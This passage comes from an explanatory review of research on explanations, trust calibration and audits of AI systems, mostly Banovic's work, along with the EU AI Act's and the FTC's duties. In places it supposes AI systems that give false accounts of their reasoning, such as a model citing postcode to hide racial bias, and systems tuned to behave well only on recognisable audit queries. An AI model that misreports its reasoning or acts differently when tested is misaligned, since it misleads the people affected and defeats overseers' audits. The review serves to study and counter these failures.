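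Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the AI system's answer first and an explanation afterwards. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of five, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's sense of what they know, describes a similar finding, in which longer explanations made users more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none and found no difference in people's confidence or in how much they said they relied on the system.

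Checking whether an answer is right is also different from checking how a system reached it. An LSAT student can verify an argument and use it safely even if the model reached its answer another way. But if a lender cites a borrower's postcode as the reason for refusing him a loan, he can verify that he lives there and still not know whether the model refused him because of his race.

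## Protecting users: design, AI literacy, audits and rules

A borrower can't protect himself from a false explanation by reading it more carefully. Banovic's group has tried to help such borrowers with better displays, guided practice in testing AI, and audits by outsiders. Lawmakers can also put duties on the companies that build and use AI. Some of these remedies help people deal with an AI system's mistakes but do little when the system gives a false account of itself.

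### Showing uncertainty

Many AI systems show a prediction without showing how likely it is to be wrong. For *Understanding Uncertainty*, Snehal Prabhudesai, Banovic and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people without mathematical training to think aloud while making decisions with three tools: an interactive chart, a model that gave only predictions, and the same model with its uncertainty displayed. Seeing the uncertainty forced participants to slow down and think analytically. They became more vigilant and less prone to over-relying on the model.

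The worked example of the two advisers shows why this could help. The good adviser is right on 70 of 100 questions, and the person alone on 60. Suppose the adviser marks 50 answers as "sure", of which 45 are right, and 50 as "unsure", of which 25 are right. If she follows the sure answers and uses her own judgement on the other 50 questions, getting 30 of them right, she gets 75 right in total, five more than by always following the adviser. But if the bad adviser, which is right only half the time, marks every answer as sure, she follows them all and gets 50 right, ten fewer than she would alone.

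The study was qualitative, so it can't show how large the benefit is. People who slow down may also reject more of the correct advice, and we can't tell from a drop in over-reliance alone whether they did.

Accurate uncertainty figures also take work to produce, which a developer can avoid by making up a confidence score. In *Lowering the computational barrier*, Prabhudesai, Banovic and colleagues (2023) say the standard methods require too much computation for the large networks that outline tumours on brain scans. Their method requires less because it applies the uncertainty calculation to a single layer of a network with 7.8 million parameters.

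Wall, Matzen and colleagues, in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, reviewed 65 papers and concluded that accuracy figures, explanations and uncertainty displays can each inform or mislead users. They call a display "trust junk" if it raises trust but has no meaningful connection to the model or its data.

### Answering passengers' questions

Most explanations of AI systems answer questions that engineers chose. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) studied what passengers would ask a self-driving car. Seventeen people watched driving videos and typed more than 300 questions to what they thought was the car, while a researcher secretly typed the replies. Nearly a quarter of the questions were about what the car could do and how it worked in general, and others challenged its decisions.

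In a second study, 83 people watched videos of six crashes or near-crashes. The researchers randomly assigned them to get no explanation, a written account of each incident, the chance to question a language model playing the car, or both the account and the chance to ask questions. Participants then took tests on what had happened and on how self-driving cars work.

| Support | Median score, incidents | Median score, AI literacy |
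|---|---|---|
| Video only | 56.7 | 64 |
| Written account | 65.1 | 64 |
| Questions and answers | 58.3 | 64 |
| Both | 65.1 | 68 |

The written account produced the clear improvement. Answering questions without the written account was not statistically better than showing the video alone. One reason may be that passengers don't know what to ask, since only 42% of the questions in that group were about the incident they had just watched. The difference in AI literacy just missed statistical significance.

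The language model, a version of GPT-3, answered questions about the incidents with 95% accuracy. On other questions, it was 61% accurate for the group that could only ask questions and 48% accurate for the group that also had the written account. The group with the written account still had the highest literacy score, so the model's answers probably don't explain the difference. A current model would probably make fewer errors, but a passenger would still have trouble spotting them.

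All the participants also came to believe, wrongly, that a self-driving car can't recognise a vehicle stopped in front of it, perhaps because they had seen only crashes and near-crashes. Unrepresentative examples can make people trust a system too little.

The videos actually showed human drivers, and the researchers rewrote experts' notes on each incident as if the car were speaking. One explanation attributed a near-collision to the car's attention being "focused on communication", and a participant in the first study asked why communicating with a server took priority over the road. The explanations were accurate about the incidents, but no AI system had made the driving decisions they described. They still raised comprehension scores, so such scores can't show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its decision.

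Although Molaei and colleagues are interested in acceptance, they want explanations to let passengers contest the car's decisions, not only persuade them that the car was right.

### Warning people in advance

A developer could tell people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, who each rated 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Beforehand, some saw no examples and others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. Another group saw both and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

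The warning had small and inconsistent effects on how people rated individual predictions, mostly when compared with the group that saw no examples. It had no significant effect on their general trust in the system once the researchers accounted for differences between participants, such as how ready they already were to trust AI. Trust ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants never saw the correct diagnoses.

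The particular cases people saw seemed to matter far more than the briefing. They explained about 31% of the variation in how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, while the briefing explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues suggest that participants noticed differences in quality, but much of this pattern could appear even if nobody did. Someone who rates every prediction 70 out of 100 is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the predictions they see are right, and 20 points off if 50% are right. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

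The experiment measured what people said about their trust, so a warning might still change whether they follow advice. It also relied on the developer to disclose the weakness, which a developer who exaggerates wouldn't do.

### Signals that are hard to fake

Liao and Sundar looked for signs of quality that a dishonest developer would find hard to copy. They borrow from the theory of costly signals in evolutionary psychology, which holds that a signal stays reliable if it is too hard to send for those who lack the quality. Anyone can display an accuracy figure, but a record of successful audits, certification by an established review board or thorough documentation is harder to produce. They recommend that the industry favour such "expensive" cues.

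Liao and Sundar count any investment of time or money as an expense, but expense alone doesn't distinguish good systems from bad ones. Suppose two developers, one with a good system and one with a bad system, would each gain $1 million from winning users' trust. A polished explanation screen costs either of them $200,000, so both build one and users can't tell from it which system is better. An outside examination also costs the first developer $200,000, but the second would have to spend $3 million on improvements before its system could pass, so only the first has a reason to take it.

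The examiner must therefore be independent. Liao and Sundar illustrate their approach with an imaginary symptom-checking app that displays a certificate from the company's own review board. They assume the company is honest, but a dishonest company could also set up a review board. They also acknowledge that expensive cues could push small companies out of the market.

### Teaching people to test AI

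Users might learn to find a system's faults themselves. In 2023 and 2024, Banovic led a $75,000 project called "Detecting and Countering Untrustworthy AI through AI Literacy". AI literacy means knowing enough to judge AI and use it sensibly, including how it works and where it fails.

In *"Here the GPT made a choice, and every choice can be biased"*, Prabhudesai, Banovic and colleagues (2025) had 47 students evaluate a language model that their university provided. The students first worked alone, then used a prototype that guided them through an end-user audit, a structured test of an AI system by the people who use it. Working alone, students without basic AI literacy struggled to understand what model bias might be and how to judge it. With guidance, their thinking became more focused and their questions more purposeful.

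Because the guided test always came second, practice may account for some of the improvement. People who ask better questions may also still misjudge the model, or stop testing it once they no longer have the guide.

Other research suggests that good habits may fade. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research on language models in education, describes a study of undergraduates who had learned about the models' limitations in a course on law and emerging technologies. They still tended to evaluate ChatGPT's answers less critically because of its human-like manner, authoritative tone and detailed responses, which the review calls "verification drift". In another study in the review, students were critical at first but came to rely on direct answers in later sessions.

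Even a diligent user sees only a small sample of a system's behaviour. If a chatbot gives harmful advice on 2% of questions, someone who asks 20 questions has a 67% chance of never encountering it. Among 100 such users, about 33 would encounter it at least once, so they could learn much more by pooling what they find. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system for organising audits by users and passing their findings to AI developers. It cites earlier research in which users detected harmful behaviour by drawing on their own experience and building on one another's discoveries. Pooling reports helps only if some users recognise the advice as harmful and the company acts on their reports.

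Relying on literacy also makes users responsible for checking a product that someone else sells. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, object that AI companies market their systems as authoritative while legally disclaiming responsibility for failures. The student study similarly criticizes universities for offering students language models despite knowing that the models can give wrong or unacceptable answers, and for leaving students to check those answers on the assumption that they have the skills to do so.

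The guided audit partly addresses this objection, since the university would supply the structure and students wouldn't have to invent their own tests. Banovic is also a co-investigator on a $75,000 project for 2025–26 on appropriate reliance on generative AI. According to its title, the project covers both individual decisions about reliance and norms, which a university or employer can help set.

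### Testing from outside

Outside auditors can test a system without depending on its users' skills or its developer's account. In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Nel Escher and Banovic (2020) presented a method for auditing the online tools that tell Americans whether they are likely to qualify for public benefits. A wrong answer can discourage a family from applying for help with food, housing or healthcare. Errors are hard to detect because they surface one household at a time, and hard to contest because an unofficial answer leaves no paper trail. The audit has four steps:

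1. Generate test households.
2. Use a program to enter their details into the tool and collect its answers.
3. Translate the official eligibility rules into code and calculate the correct answers.
4. Compare the two sets of answers to find errors.

Escher and Banovic tried this on a real tool, using households modelled on census data, and found major errors and examples that reproduced them. According to a newspaper headline listed in Banovic's CV, it was a Pennsylvania tool that may have been telling potential applicants they didn't qualify.

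An explanation might not have exposed such errors. If a tool uses the wrong income limit, "your income is above the limit" will sound convincing to a family that doesn't know the right one. Testing also works when somebody hides a system's real rules. Many law students trusted the bail model, but an auditor could have caught it by comparing its decisions on defendants who differed only in race. That test would miss a model that used postcode in place of race, so the auditor would also need to compare results across racial groups.

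An audit of this kind needs correct answers to compare with, and translating law into code is error-prone. In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues, including Banovic, watched 15 teams turn a bankruptcy statute into software. Even the tools built by the six teams with legal experts mostly gave incorrect legal advice and applied standards that were too harsh. Participants didn't recognise the errors. Auditors could make the same sort of mistake in the third step. They can at least check by hand the cases where the tool and their own code give different answers, but they would miss any error that both share.

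Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer set by law. In *"Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?"*, Das Antar, Huan and Banovic (2025) suggest using expert knowledge as the benchmark. Engineers add guardrails to steer a model's output, and the paper's method measures how much each guardrail brings the model into line with experts. The researchers tested it on judging résumés and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The method is meant for engineers who control the guardrails. Any mistake in the experts' judgement would carry over into the results.

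Audits also go out of date when a developer updates the system. A dishonest developer who could recognise the auditors' queries might make the system behave well only on those queries. Realistic test cases, such as households modelled on census data, make the queries harder to recognise.

### Duties to explain and to tell the truth

Banovic has called for regulation on subjects other than explaining AI decisions. Im, Banovic and colleagues (2023) tested easier-to-find advertising controls on Facebook with 110 people, and argued in *Less is Not More* that regulators should give companies specific, research-based requirements for such controls. The bankruptcy study urged policymakers to treat legal software with more scepticism. Banovic also spoke at Apple in November 2024 and August 2025 on "Informing and Communicating Responsible AI Policy through Design Probes", but the title doesn't show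 which policies he favours. Any implications of his research for laws on explaining AI decisions are therefore inferences, not positions he has stated.

Jabbour, Banovic and colleagues noted that recent regulatory guidance had called for explanations to reduce the harm from models' errors, but the heatmaps in their hospital trial didn't prevent that harm. A duty to explain protects people even less if the explanation needn't be true. For example, a lender that refuses people because of their race could comply by citing their postcode.

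The European Union's AI Act treats the two duties differently depending on who receives the information. It sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people for loans or jobs. Article 13 requires the company that provides such a system to give the organisations using it instructions that are "correct" as well as clear, including information about accuracy. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the explanation to be faithful to the model. A court might decide that a lie isn't a meaningful explanation, but a lender could also pass on a false explanation in good faith because the software it bought produced one.

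Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the system's output and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. That awareness won't help much if they can't tell which outputs are wrong, and some clinicians in the hospital trial couldn't. Banovic co-organised a workshop on the challenges of human oversight at a 2026 conference in Barcelona.

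Articles 13 and 14 don't yet bind companies. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as lending and hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A chess coach like the one in Banovic's experiment wouldn't normally count as high-risk, even if it exaggerated a great deal.

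A ban on deceptive advertising applies directly to exaggerated claims, whether or not a system is high-risk. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. The order bars Workado from making claims about its products' effectiveness without reliable evidence. The commission could act under existing consumer protection law, but it needed a claim specific enough to test and test results showing that the claim was false. A chatbot that gives bad advice in a confident tone may never state an accuracy figure that could be tested.
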